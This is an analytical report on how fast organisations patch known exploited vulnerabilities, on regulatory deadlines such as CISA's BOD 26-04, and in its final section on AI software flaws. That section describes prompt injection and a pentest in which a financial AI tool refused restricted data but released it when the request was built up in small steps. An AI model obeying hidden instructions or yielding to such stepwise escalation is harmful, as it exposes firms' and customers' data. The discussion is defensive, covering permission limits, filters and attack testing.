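Financial firms' advantage looks less certain in older data. Edwards's *Examining CISA KEV Performance in the Financial Sector* used Bitsight's scans from 2023 and found that financial organisations worldwide took a median of about four months to fix a KEV, 55 days less than organisations in general. But those in the US were 2 days slower than the global norm, and those in Europe were a month slower.

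Edwards appears to compare both regions with the median for all organisations. If so, financial organisations elsewhere must have been much faster to bring the worldwide financial median so low. This counts against the view that supervision explains the advantage, since banks in the US and Europe were already closely supervised in 2023.

Financial firms also differed widely from one another. The few capital markets firms in the sample, which include brokers and exchanges, fixed half of their KEVs in 45 days, compared with 174 days for all organisations. But they were also the most likely to have a KEV, which Edwards attributes to their varied technology and large internet presence. Credit unions had the lowest exposure, probably because most need little more than a website for customers.

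Banking, investment management and the broad "financial services" category made the sector slower overall. Banks were average worldwide, although US banks did fairly well. Edwards' examples of financial services companies include Allianz and Transamerica, so at least some insurers were in one of the slower groups. The differences within finance were larger than the 55-day gap between finance and everyone else, even though nearly all of these firms have a financial supervisor.

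SecurityScorecard's study ranked finance among the slowest sectors, with a median of 426 days, and utilities among the fastest, with 270 days. It covered all flaws visible from the internet, most of which attackers never use. Edwards found that US financial organisations in particular let flaws outside the KEV catalogue linger. A bank could therefore rank well on KEVs but badly overall because it fixes the most dangerous flaws first, which is a sensible use of limited staff.

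### The product can matter more than the sector

In April 2025 Tenable published average repair times by sector for 17 flaws, mostly in edge devices. CISA had added all 17 to its KEV catalogue in 2024. For each group of flaws, Tenable identified the three fastest and three slowest sectors.

| Product | Fastest sector's average | Slowest sector's average |
|---|---|---|
| FortiManager | A week or less | About a week |
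| SonicWall SonicOS | 6 days (engineering) | 52 days (consulting) |
| Juniper Junos OS | 80 days (shipping and transportation) | Over 420 days (food and beverage) |
| Fortinet FortiOS | 172 days (software, internet and technology) | Over 260 days (consulting) |
| Ivanti gateways, two flaws used together | Over 260 days | Just under 300 days |

Even the slowest sectors fixed the FortiManager flaw in about a week, but the fastest took more than 260 days to fix the two Ivanti flaws. No sector was fast on every flaw. Consulting firms were the fastest to fix two flaws in Citrix gateways, at 160 days, but the slowest to fix those in FortiOS and SonicWall. Shipping companies were the fastest to fix Juniper's flaws but among the slowest to fix a flaw in Cisco firewalls.

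Regulated sectors had mixed results too. Banking, finance and insurance companies averaged 45 days to fix a flaw in Palo Alto Networks gateways, while most sectors took more than 100. Energy companies and utilities were among the three slowest sectors to fix the Cisco flaw, while government was among the three fastest, averaging 116 days. Healthcare was the second-fastest sector to fix a flaw in Fortinet's FortiClient management server, but it averaged 71 days, compared with 12 for telecoms companies.

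The ranking for any single product is unreliable, because a few neglected machines can raise an average a lot and the Palo Alto flaw affected fewer of Tenable's customers than the other flaws did. But if regulation had a large and general effect, regulated sectors should have ranked near the top for most products, and they did not.

### Hospitals and utilities

There is less evidence on hospitals than on banks. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reported that healthcare organisations were average in both exposure and repair in Bitsight's 2023 data. Technology companies had the highest exposure to critical KEVs but fixed them fastest, in 93 days. This matches Moody's later finding about software companies.

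Verizon has newer but less direct evidence. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of healthcare breaches and 22% of breaches in finance and insurance, compared with 38% in manufacturing and 40% in public administration. The low shares do not necessarily mean that hospitals and banks patch well, because the shares also depend on how often attackers get in by other means, such as phishing.

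Verizon also warns that reporting rules affect comparisons between industries. About 96% of the healthcare incidents in its data were confirmed data leaks, compared with 34% of those in finance. This is probably because many healthcare cases enter the data when a leak has to be reported, whereas the financial cases include many attacks that only disrupted a service. Hospitals are unlikely to be as much worse at protecting data as these figures suggest.

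Outside scans are a poor guide to how fast hospitals and utilities patch, because they normally miss machines on internal networks, such as infusion pumps, medical scanners and most of the equipment that controls a power station. Moody's cites NIST guidance that patching industrial control systems is often slower, since updates need extensive testing, can interrupt physical processes and may not exist for older equipment. A utility can therefore do very well on outside scans and still run old, vulnerable software in its plants.

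### Does regulation cause the difference?

Moody's thinks regulation is part of the explanation for banks. In its 2025 survey of 228 banks with $46 trillion in combined assets, nearly all had a patch management policy and a vulnerability management programme. Among the banks surveyed, 92% took part in groups that share threat information, and 94% had agreements requiring critical vendors to report incidents or vulnerabilities promptly. Supervisors in the US and Europe require much of this.

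But a bank can have a policy and still patch slowly. If nearly all banks have one, it can't explain why some patch faster than others. A survey of banks also can't show how many unregulated companies have similar policies.

The most obvious alternative explanation to regulation is money. A growing share of the surveyed banks spend more than 10% of their technology budget on cybersecurity. Banks have reason to do so whatever regulators want, because they hold customers' money, which attracts criminals, and depend on customers' confidence. Moody's expects smaller institutions to be less well prepared because they have fewer resources, even though they are also supervised. But regulation may cause some of the spending. If so, comparing only banks and companies with equal cybersecurity budgets would understate the effect of the rules.

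The technology banks use could make them look slower or faster at patching than they are. Bitsight (2024) found that some KEVs were ten times as likely to appear in certain industries or places as in others. According to Edwards, financial organisations were about 25% more likely than the global average to have vulnerabilities in Ivanti products. Even the fastest sectors took more than 260 days to fix two Ivanti flaws, so a bank with an Ivanti gateway could look slow next to a company that used something easier to patch. Banks may therefore be better at patching than their medians suggest. But many also depend on decades-old core systems, which outside scans would mostly miss.

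Network size probably doesn't explain the banks' faster repairs, since it has no clear relationship with speed.

The scans may make regulated firms look faster at patching than they are. Bitsight counts a machine moved behind a firewall as fixed, so a bank that responds to its supervisor by taking systems off the internet will appear to patch faster. Students' devices may also account for some of education's poor record. Moody's tries to exclude machines that belong to an organisation's users, but it finds students' devices hard to separate from a university's own.

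Regulation alone doesn't easily explain the figures for telecoms and real estate. Telecoms companies' large networks would explain their high exposure but not their slow repairs. Real estate firms have low exposure without bank-style supervision, perhaps because they have few internet-facing systems. Regulation may work better in finance because supervisors inspect firms' patching more closely, but the sector figures can't separate the effect of closer inspection from that of finance firms' higher budgets.

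The best evidence that rules matter comes from US federal agencies, which have to meet CISA's deadlines for fixing known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Help Net Security reported that agencies were 56% more likely to meet these deadlines than other organisations, for which they are only recommendations. This is more specific than a difference in medians because it measures whether organisations did what the rule requires. But agencies also differ from companies in their technology and staffing, and might have been faster even without the rule.

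### How to test it

A better test would follow the same organisations before and after a rule takes effect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets security rules for financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Analysts could compare the change in patching speed at European banks with the change at similar European companies outside the act (a difference-in-differences design).

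Suppose banks had 40% of their KEV instances still open after 30 days before the act, and 28% afterwards. Over the same period, the share at the other companies fell from 50% to 45%. The estimated effect of the act is the change at the banks minus the change at the other companies:

(28 − 40) − (45 − 50) = −7 percentage points

Five of the banks' 12 points of improvement might have happened anyway, for example because patching software got better. The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, so the analysts should check that the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. This check should start with data from well before 2025, since banks had time to prepare. The analysts should also leave out companies that came under new security rules of their own during the period.

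Comparing Edwards' 2023 figures for finance with Moody's later figures for banks would not show the act's effect, for the same reasons that the two sources' overall medians can't be compared.

To find out whether regulated organisations patch faster, analysts would need scans from inside organisations' networks. They should compare the same flaw in the same product, include flaws that remain unfixed, and match organisations by the number of machines they run. Qualys' records would be a good starting point if Qualys added each customer's sector and regulatory status. Comparing large and small banks under the same rules would then give some idea of how far money affects patching speed.

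Federal deadlines allow a different test because they vary by flaw, from one week to six months according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* If agencies patch because of the deadline, their survival curves should drop sharply just before it, however long it is. Companies' curves for the same flaws should drop much less at that point. If agencies are faster only because they have better staff or simpler networks, their curves should be lower throughout, with no drop at the due date.

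## What patching deadlines do regulators set, and are they met?

US federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days under a CISA directive that takes full effect on 7 December 2026. Few other regulated organisations face a deadline that short. The payment-card standard allows a month for critical patches, and EU law lets banks set their own deadlines. Federal agencies met CISA's earlier deadlines more often than other organisations did, but inspectors still found thousands of overdue flaws at one department.

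### CISA's four tests

The directive, BOD 26-04, dates from 10 June 2026. Federal civilian agencies have a legal duty to comply with it, though it does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, so that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
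- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the vulnerable software, or reveal everything on the system? If not, the control is "partial".

The answers can combine in 16 ways.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
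|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEV, exposed machine | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| KEV, internal machine | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Other flaw, exposed machine | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Other flaw, internal machine | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

Triage here means a forensic check for signs that an intruder has already broken in. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes it as compulsory for every known exploited vulnerability (KEV) that gives an attacker total control, but the table requires it only if the machine is also exposed or the attack can be automated.

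Any three yes answers lead to a three-day deadline. With fewer, the deadline depends on which answers are yes. A KEV must be fixed within 14 days even if the other three answers are no, but a flaw whose only yes is for total control can wait until the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild. The deadlines count calendar days, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, a guide from a security contractor, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday.

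CISA requires triage because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes CISA's recommended timetable, which starts at the KEV listing. Within two hours, an agency decides whether the flaw needs triage. During the first day, it copies the data in memory, which is lost when the machine loses power, and then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for stolen data, hidden access and movement to other machines, and completes a report by the end of the third day.

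### One flaw through the tests: PHP in October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 CISA urged organisations to patch two PHP flaws, known as php2shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). On Monday 26 October it added both to the KEV catalogue and gave agencies until Thursday to patch them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

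An attacker who can run code on a server can usually take it over, so the exploit probably gives total control. It was less clear whether attackers could reliably automate it. Nobody published a working exploit for several days, but by that weekend a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded several successful attacks on honeypots (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The deadlines below cover both cases, whether or not the exploit can be reliably automated.

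| Server running PHP | Before KEV listing, automatable | Before KEV listing, not automatable | After KEV listing, automatable | After KEV listing, not automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 3 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| Internal server | 60 days | Next upgrade | 3 days and triage | 14 days |

If the exploit was automatable, an agency with a public website should have patched within three days of the first warning, without waiting for the listing. The listing mattered much more for internal servers, because it cut the deadline from 60 days or longer to either 14 or three days.

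An agency can often gain time by taking a machine off the internet, and Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines change with exposure. That would not have helped here if the flaws were automatable, because once they were in the catalogue, the agency would have had three days to patch the internal server, the same as for the public website.

The full table was not yet compulsory in October, but CISA was already setting different due dates for different KEVs. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance blog, lists six that CISA added on 26 August. Two, in Citrix gateways and Microsoft's SQL Server, had to be fixed within three days. The other four had to be fixed within 14 days. Two of those four date from 2015 and are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine.

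Most owners of PHP servers took much longer than three days to patch. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 42 million PHP services facing the internet, and Greig reported on 27 October that their owners had patched just over 10 million, about a quarter, in the six days since the 21st, even though the flaws had caused global alarm. Many of the remaining sites run versions so old that their owners probably cannot update them. CISA advised taking such systems offline, and dozens of governments and businesses had already taken sites down while they dealt with the flaws.

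### How the new rule differs from the old ones

BOD 26-04 replaces two directives. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered internet-facing systems and set deadlines by severity score. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix a high-severity one. BOD 22-01, from 2021, covered KEVs. By default, it gave agencies six months to fix those with CVE numbers from before 2021 and two weeks to fix the rest.

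Under the 2021 deadlines, CISA gave each KEV its own due date and sometimes allowed only a week, so Tenable's description of them as "flat" is not quite right. But the date was the same for every machine with the flaw, whether it was a public web server or a computer in a locked room. Now the fix for one flaw can be due in three days on the web server and in 14 days on the other machine.

The other big change is that agencies may delay fixing some flaws. CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said this should free up time for the urgent flaws.

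Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Even at 1%, an agency with 500,000 open instances would have 5,000 in the three-day group, and they would not arrive evenly. A flaw like php2shell can put every public website an agency runs into that group on the same evening.

### Who answers the four questions?

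The agency decides for itself whether a machine is exposed, and CISA publishes the other three answers. CISA says it does this for every CVE, but Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that 45.8% of CVEs have CISA's ratings. VulnCheck sells its own ratings, so it gains from pointing out the gap. CISA only began publishing these ratings in 2024, so many of the unrated CVEs may be older flaws. When a flaw has no rating, the agency has to judge for itself whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give the attacker.

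A vendor's first description of a flaw can also understate how serious it is. Citrix patched the gateway flaw on 30 June 2026 and described it as a memory error that could make the device unstable. On 14 August the security firm watchTowr showed that an attacker could use it to run code without logging in, and attacks began soon afterwards, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

If the table had already been in force, an agency that believed Citrix's description would have rated the control as partial and the attack, perhaps, as not automatable. It would then have had 60 days to patch an exposed gateway, until 29 August if it counted from the patch's release. With the correct ratings, the deadline would have been 3 July. The KEV listing eventually corrected the mistake, but its deadline was also 29 August, about two weeks after watchTowr published.

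The judgement about automation matters even more across many flaws, because CISA's table lets a fix wait until the next upgrade only if the attack is not automatable. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it is not. If an agency made the same assumption, no flaw would qualify for deferral, and the 60% that the large agency could postpone would be due within 60 days instead. AI makes that assumption more reasonable, since it can take over steps of an attack that used to need a skilled person. Whether the directive reduces work as promised therefore depends partly on how CISA rates automation as attackers' tools improve.

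### Which rules bind companies?

CISA's deadlines do not bind private firms, but they affect some through federal contracts. The directive tells agencies to review their contracts with companies that run federal systems and work out what needs to change. The law firm Wiley Rein expects the new requirements to appear in future contracts (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). It also calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a standard that every organisation should meet.

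From 7 December 2026, FedRAMP requires the cloud providers it certifies to follow CISA's timelines for patching known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), unless they have a valid technical reason not to. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of those that still do not comply. FedRAMP originally planned to make its new rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028.

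A cloud provider that falls behind can therefore lose its federal business. The 2021 directive required the agencies themselves to report on their KEVs but did not penalise them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

For banks, hospitals and shops, the rules vary in both legal force and precision.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Legal force | Patching deadline |
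|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card standard (PCI DSS 4.0.1) | Businesses that handle card data | Contract | One month for critical flaws |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | EU financial firms | Law | The firm sets its own |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Law, with most duties from 11 December 2027 | "Without delay" |
| HIPAA Security Rule of 2003 | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Law | No number of days |
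| US medical-device law of 2022 | Makers of connected medical devices | Law | "As soon as possible" for the most dangerous flaws |
| FDA guidance of 2016 | Makers of medical devices | Guidance | 60 days to distribute a fix for a dangerous flaw |

An industry body writes the payment-card standard, and the card companies enforce it through their contracts. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes a one-month deadline for critical and high-severity patches, but that comes from version 4.0, which expired at the end of 2024. Version 4.0.1 keeps the deadline only for critical flaws and lets businesses decide how soon to install other patches. Businesses also rank the risks themselves, so they have some say over which flaws count as critical.

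Under DORA, a 2024 Commission regulation requires most financial firms to scan the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a week. Firms must also set deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for escalating missed deadlines, but the rules do not specify a number of days. One bank could give itself a week and another two months, and both could meet the letter of the requirement, although a supervisor might object to the second.

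The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the companies that make products, so it doesn't require the organisations that use them, such as hospitals and factories, to install patches. It should lead manufacturers to release patches sooner and to keep releasing them for longer, because they must normally support a product for at least five years.

The US health department's Security Rule requires hospitals to assess and reduce the risks to electronic patient records. In January 2025 the department proposed adding fixed deadlines of 15 days for patches that address critical risks and 30 days for high ones. These deadlines would bind hospitals only if the department adopts them in a final rule. The 15-day deadline would be demanding, since Verizon found a median of 43 days to fully patch a KEV.

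Medical devices come under separate rules because a hospital often cannot patch them without the manufacturer. The 2022 law requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for issuing patches, on a regular cycle for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Under 2016 guidance from the FDA, which regulates the devices, a maker that learns of a flaw posing an uncontrolled risk should tell customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. Even if the maker meets these targets, the device can remain vulnerable for up to two months before the hospital can start installing the fix.

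Insurers could spread CISA's deadlines to more companies than any regulator does. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that the federal timetable does not bind insurers but may become their benchmark. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that underwriters already ask applicants how quickly they fix known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). An insurer would also find it easier to dispute a claim if the breach came through a KEV that the company had left unpatched past CISA's due date.

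### Do organisations meet the deadlines?

The full table becomes compulsory on 7 December, so nobody can yet know how well agencies will comply with it. The evidence on compliance with the older, mostly longer deadlines is mixed.

Bitsight found that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet KEV deadlines, but that is a relative figure, not the share of deadlines they met. If other organisations met 40% of their deadlines, for example, agencies would have met about 62%.

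Government bodies in Tenable's data took an average of 116 days to fix the Cisco firewall flaw, which CISA had told federal agencies to fix within seven days. This shows that one of the fastest sectors can still take far longer than CISA's deadline. It doesn't show that a typical federal agency was more than three months late, because Tenable's government customers may include state, local and foreign bodies that CISA cannot command.

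The DOI Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Interior Department, found the same problem there. It reported 9,384 known exploited vulnerabilities that the department had not fixed within the required time. That is several times the number of entries in the whole catalogue, so the inspectors must have counted each instance of a vulnerability separately. We can't calculate a compliance rate from this number without knowing how many instances the department fixed on time. *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking* (Doyle, 2025), which appears to cover the same inspection, reported that the department had fallen short despite past warnings.

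Annual audits are too slow to police a three-day patching deadline. Federal law requires agencies and their inspectors general to review information security every year. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) came out in July 2026, about nine months after that fiscal year ended.

CISA can follow progress more closely through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a programme that collects security data from agencies' networks. But GAO recommended that CISA and its parent department address problems with the quality of that data, and the department agreed. If a server is missing from the data, the programme's dashboard will not show its overdue patches. Equifax's scan similarly missed the portal that attackers used.

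Commercial data suggest the new deadlines will be hard to meet. In Qualys' records for 2025, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw, so the share open after three days would have been larger. Many of those instances were on internal machines, which would now have to be patched within 14 days. But 35% were still open after 28 days, twice the 14-day limit that now applies to any KEV. Most of Qualys' customers had no legal duty to meet CISA's deadlines, so agencies may do better.

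### Are short deadlines a good idea?

One argument for short deadlines is that attackers are already exploiting a KEV when the deadline is set, so every extra day gives them another chance. A deadline also gives the security team authority to patch when another department does not want its system switched off for an evening. And if agencies plan their work around CISA's due dates, shorter deadlines should lead them to make some repairs sooner.

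The tiers address the common objection that if every flaw has an urgent deadline, none gets priority. An agency that used to rush to fix a severe but unexploited flaw on an isolated machine can now leave it until the next upgrade and have its staff work on the public web server instead.

A three-day deadline leaves very little time for testing, and an agency that restarts a machine in a hurry may erase the traces that triage is supposed to find. It is hard to judge how often haste does harm, because the published figures on patching speed count successful repairs but not the outages that patches cause. In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to contact it if they would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. The guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, according to the same alert, and agencies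 could meet a three-day deadline for those only by finding some other protection.

A deadline can also encourage fixes that look better than they are. Each agency decides for itself whether a machine counts as exposed to the internet, and answering "no" can extend the deadline from three days to 14, or from 14 to 60. Moving the machine behind a firewall before answering "no" at least lowers the risk from outside, but a careless "no" only extends the deadline. CISA has some protection against this because agencies must let it scan their systems from the internet and must confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter, according to its announcement of the directive (CISA, 2026).

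FedRAMP explicitly accepts partial fixes. A cloud provider doesn't have to fully repair a flaw once it has mitigated it enough that attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet. This is sensible when a patch would break the service, but it also lets a provider comply while the vulnerable code is still running. Regulators should therefore record mitigated and patched flaws separately.

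Judging agencies by their compliance rate can reward the wrong behaviour. If two agencies each have 100 instances due in three days, one that fixes 90 on day 3 and never fixes the other ten has a compliance rate of 90%. One that tests the patch for longer and fixes all 100 on day 5 has a rate of 0%.

| | Fixed on time | Still open on day 60 | Total exposure over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 90% | 10 | 90 × 3 + 10 × 60 = 870 instance-days |
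| Second agency | 0% | 0 | 100 × 5 = 500 instance-days |

The first agency has the better compliance rate, but its machines were exposed for longer in total, and an attacker can still use the ten it left open. Fixing those ten after the deadline does not improve the agency's score. CISA could remove this incentive to neglect overdue flaws by publishing survival curves for each deadline group, which would show how many flaws agencies fixed on time and how long they took to fix the rest.

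## Is AI-enabled software patched differently from other software?

Firms patch most of an AI product as they would any other software, but nobody can patch the model's behaviour in the usual sense. A bank can replace a faulty library and confirm that the fault is gone, but if its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a customer's document, the bank can only make this rarer or less harmful.

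Customers of Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), also leave most of the serious flaws in their AI applications unfixed. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports a fix rate of 38.4% in 2026, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

### Who can fix each layer?

An AI product has several layers, and the firm that uses it does not control all of them.

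| Layer | Example of a flaw | Who can fix it | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code and libraries | A web form that passes commands to the database | The firm or its software supplier | Patch or rewrite the code |
| Server that runs the model | Heavy queries that make the service unusable | Whoever hosts the model | Patch the server, limit requests |
| Gateways and agent frameworks | An address that runs any code sent to it | The maintainers write the fix, the firm installs it | Update, then replace exposed passwords and keys |
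| Tools and permissions | An assistant that can read more records than its job requires | The firm | Remove the access |
| The model | Obeying instructions hidden in a document | Whoever trains the model | Retrain, or add protection around the model |

The top layer causes many of the problems. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), the most common finding in tests of AI applications was SQL injection, an old flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. It made up 19.4% of findings in 2024, while prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, made up 11.5%.

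The same report describes three tests at financial technology companies that show how the fix depends on the layer. None of the fixes required a new model. At one company, testers overloaded a fraud-detection model with complex queries, so the company limited the number of requests. In another test, a fraud-detection model revealed customers' personal details, and the fix included limiting its access to the data fields it needed. In the third, a financial analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data but provided it when the tester worked up to the request in small steps. The testers recommended tighter permissions for each tool the model could use.

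Only a firm that trains or adapts its own model can retrain it. Many firms send their queries to a model on a provider's servers and have to wait for the provider to improve it. The provider may also change the model without the firm asking, so the firm may need to test software that it never updated.

### AI tools in the KEV catalogue

Attackers have repeatedly exploited the frameworks and gateways that connect models to a firm's data. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, an open-source drag-and-drop tool for building AI agents, to its KEV catalogue (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). CISA has since added more Langflow flaws, and one from March 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patch exists.

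The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a feature that lets anyone run an AI workflow that its owner has made public. An attacker could send their own workflow with the request, and Langflow would run any code inside it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the first attacks, which the security firm recorded on honeypots it set up within hours of the advisory. The later dates in the table come from the official CVE entry (MITRE, *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint*, 2026), the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), and Langflow's announcement of the new version (2026).

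| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Langflow's maintainers publish the advisory |
| 18 March | Attackers try the flaw on the honeypots, about 20 hours later |
| 20 March | The CVE entry becomes public |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 26 March | Researchers show that the supposedly fixed version is still vulnerable |
| 8 April | Federal agencies' deadline |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, which fixes the flaw |

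Langflow's release notes and the US National Vulnerability Database both indicated that version 1.8.2 fixed CVE-2026-33017. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) of the software security company JFrog report that they ran a public exploit against 1.8.2 and it worked. They recommended a pre-release build of 1.9, which blocked the exploit.

A firm that installed 1.8.2 on 20 March might have recorded a time to remediate of three days while its server was still vulnerable. A scanner that only compares version numbers with a database would also have reported the server as patched until somebody corrected the database. The maintainers' advisory already listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and after JFrog alerted them they quickly corrected the range of affected versions in GitHub's advisory database. But on 21 May the CVE entry still labelled a link to version 1.8.2 as a patch,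 though it listed every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable.

CISA rated the attack as automatable and as giving attackers total control. Under the new federal table, agencies would have had until 28 March to act, more than two weeks before Langflow announced the fixed version. They could still have met that deadline by taking Langflow offline or blocking access to the vulnerable feature.

Updating would not have been enough for a firm that attackers had already reached. Langflow servers often hold keys to cloud accounts, databases and commercial AI models, and some of the attackers Sysdig observed searched for these keys. Sysdig therefore advised owners of exposed servers to replace their keys and passwords as well. It also suspects that data science teams, who run many of these servers, patch less regularly than the teams that run a firm's main systems. That is plausible, but Sysdig gives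 no measurements to support it, and it sells software that detects such attacks.

Langflow recommends installing a new version separately, testing existing workflows on it, and only then upgrading the main installation, as careful firms do with other software. Firms following this advice would soon have had to repeat the process, because ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw, in versions up to and including 1.10.0.

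LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets a firm send requests to many models and manage the keys and costs in one place. Its maintainers published an advisory about a database flaw on 20 April 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. According to the title of Clark's (2026) report, *CVE-2026-42208*, an attack was discovered 36 hours after disclosure. The 36 hours may not start on 20 April, because *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) dates the exploitation to the end of the month. CISA had listed the flaw by 11 May, and in June it added a second LiteLLM flaw, which let attackers run commands (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*).

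Firms use n8n to automate tasks, with or without AI. Its developers fixed a flaw in December 2025, months before CISA added it to the KEV list on 11 March 2026 and gave agencies two weeks to install the fix, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck's *n8n needs more KEV* reports that more than 14,000 installations were still vulnerable after the listing. Without the total number of installations, this count cannot show how quickly owners patched.

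The n8n flaw also shows a weakness in rating flaws one at a time. An attacker must log in to use it, and CISA rated it not automatable in MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613*. But VulnCheck points out that a public exploit combines it with another n8n flaw that bypasses the login. If the combined attack is automatable, an internal server with both flaws should get the three-day deadline in CISA's table, rather than the 14 days the original rating would give.

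All of these are ordinary programming mistakes in software that serves AI. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions would rarely qualify for the KEV catalogue, which requires a CVE number and a clear action for affected organisations. Vendors sometimes obtain CVE numbers for prompt injection in their products, but a bank that finds the problem in its own assistant normally has no reason to. The patching times measured by Verizon, Qualys and Moody's therefore cover very little of what can go wrong with a model.

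### Why prompt injection has no patch

The LiteLLM database flaw is a useful comparison. LiteLLM put each user's access key directly into a database query, so an attacker could send a command in place of a key. Programmers know how to prevent this by sending the query and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

A language model has no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text. It receives its instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of text, and has learned from examples which parts to follow. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model may still follow them. A firm also cannot delete everything that looks like an instruction, because, as Cobalt notes, the model needs to understand the context. For example,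 an assistant needs to read the instructions in a contract to summarise it.

Developers can reduce the problem in three ways. Retraining makes the model less likely to follow hidden instructions, but can also make it ignore legitimate ones. Filters remove suspicious text before the model reads it or block suspicious answers afterwards, but attackers can reword their text to get past them. Narrower permissions don't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions, but they limit what it can do when it follows them. For example, an assistant can't fetch other customers' records if its account has no access to them, however the attacker words the instructions.

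Permissions are the most dependable of these because ordinary code enforces them. They also work well for the worst cases. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, based on tests by the consultancy's own staff, describes prompt injection as a lower risk that can become serious when an attacker combines it with another flaw. Fixing the other flaw may therefore remove most of the danger. However, restricting permissions makes an assistant less useful, since people must do the work themselves if it can't send emails or change records.

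Testing also works differently. After a normal patch, the firm can check that the faulty code is gone. After retraining or filtering, it has to run many attacks and count how many succeed. Suppose 300 test attacks all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when *n* attacks all fail, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 attacks without a single success.

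This calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones. Attackers keep changing their wording until something works, so a model that resists last month's attacks may be much weaker against new ones. The firm should regularly add new attacks to the test and repeat it whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

### How often do firms fix flaws in AI applications?

Cobalt has published the most detailed figures. The 2025 figures for APIs come from SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025). Cobalt counts a finding as serious if the testers rate its risk high or critical.

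| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI findings that were serious | 32% | 32% |
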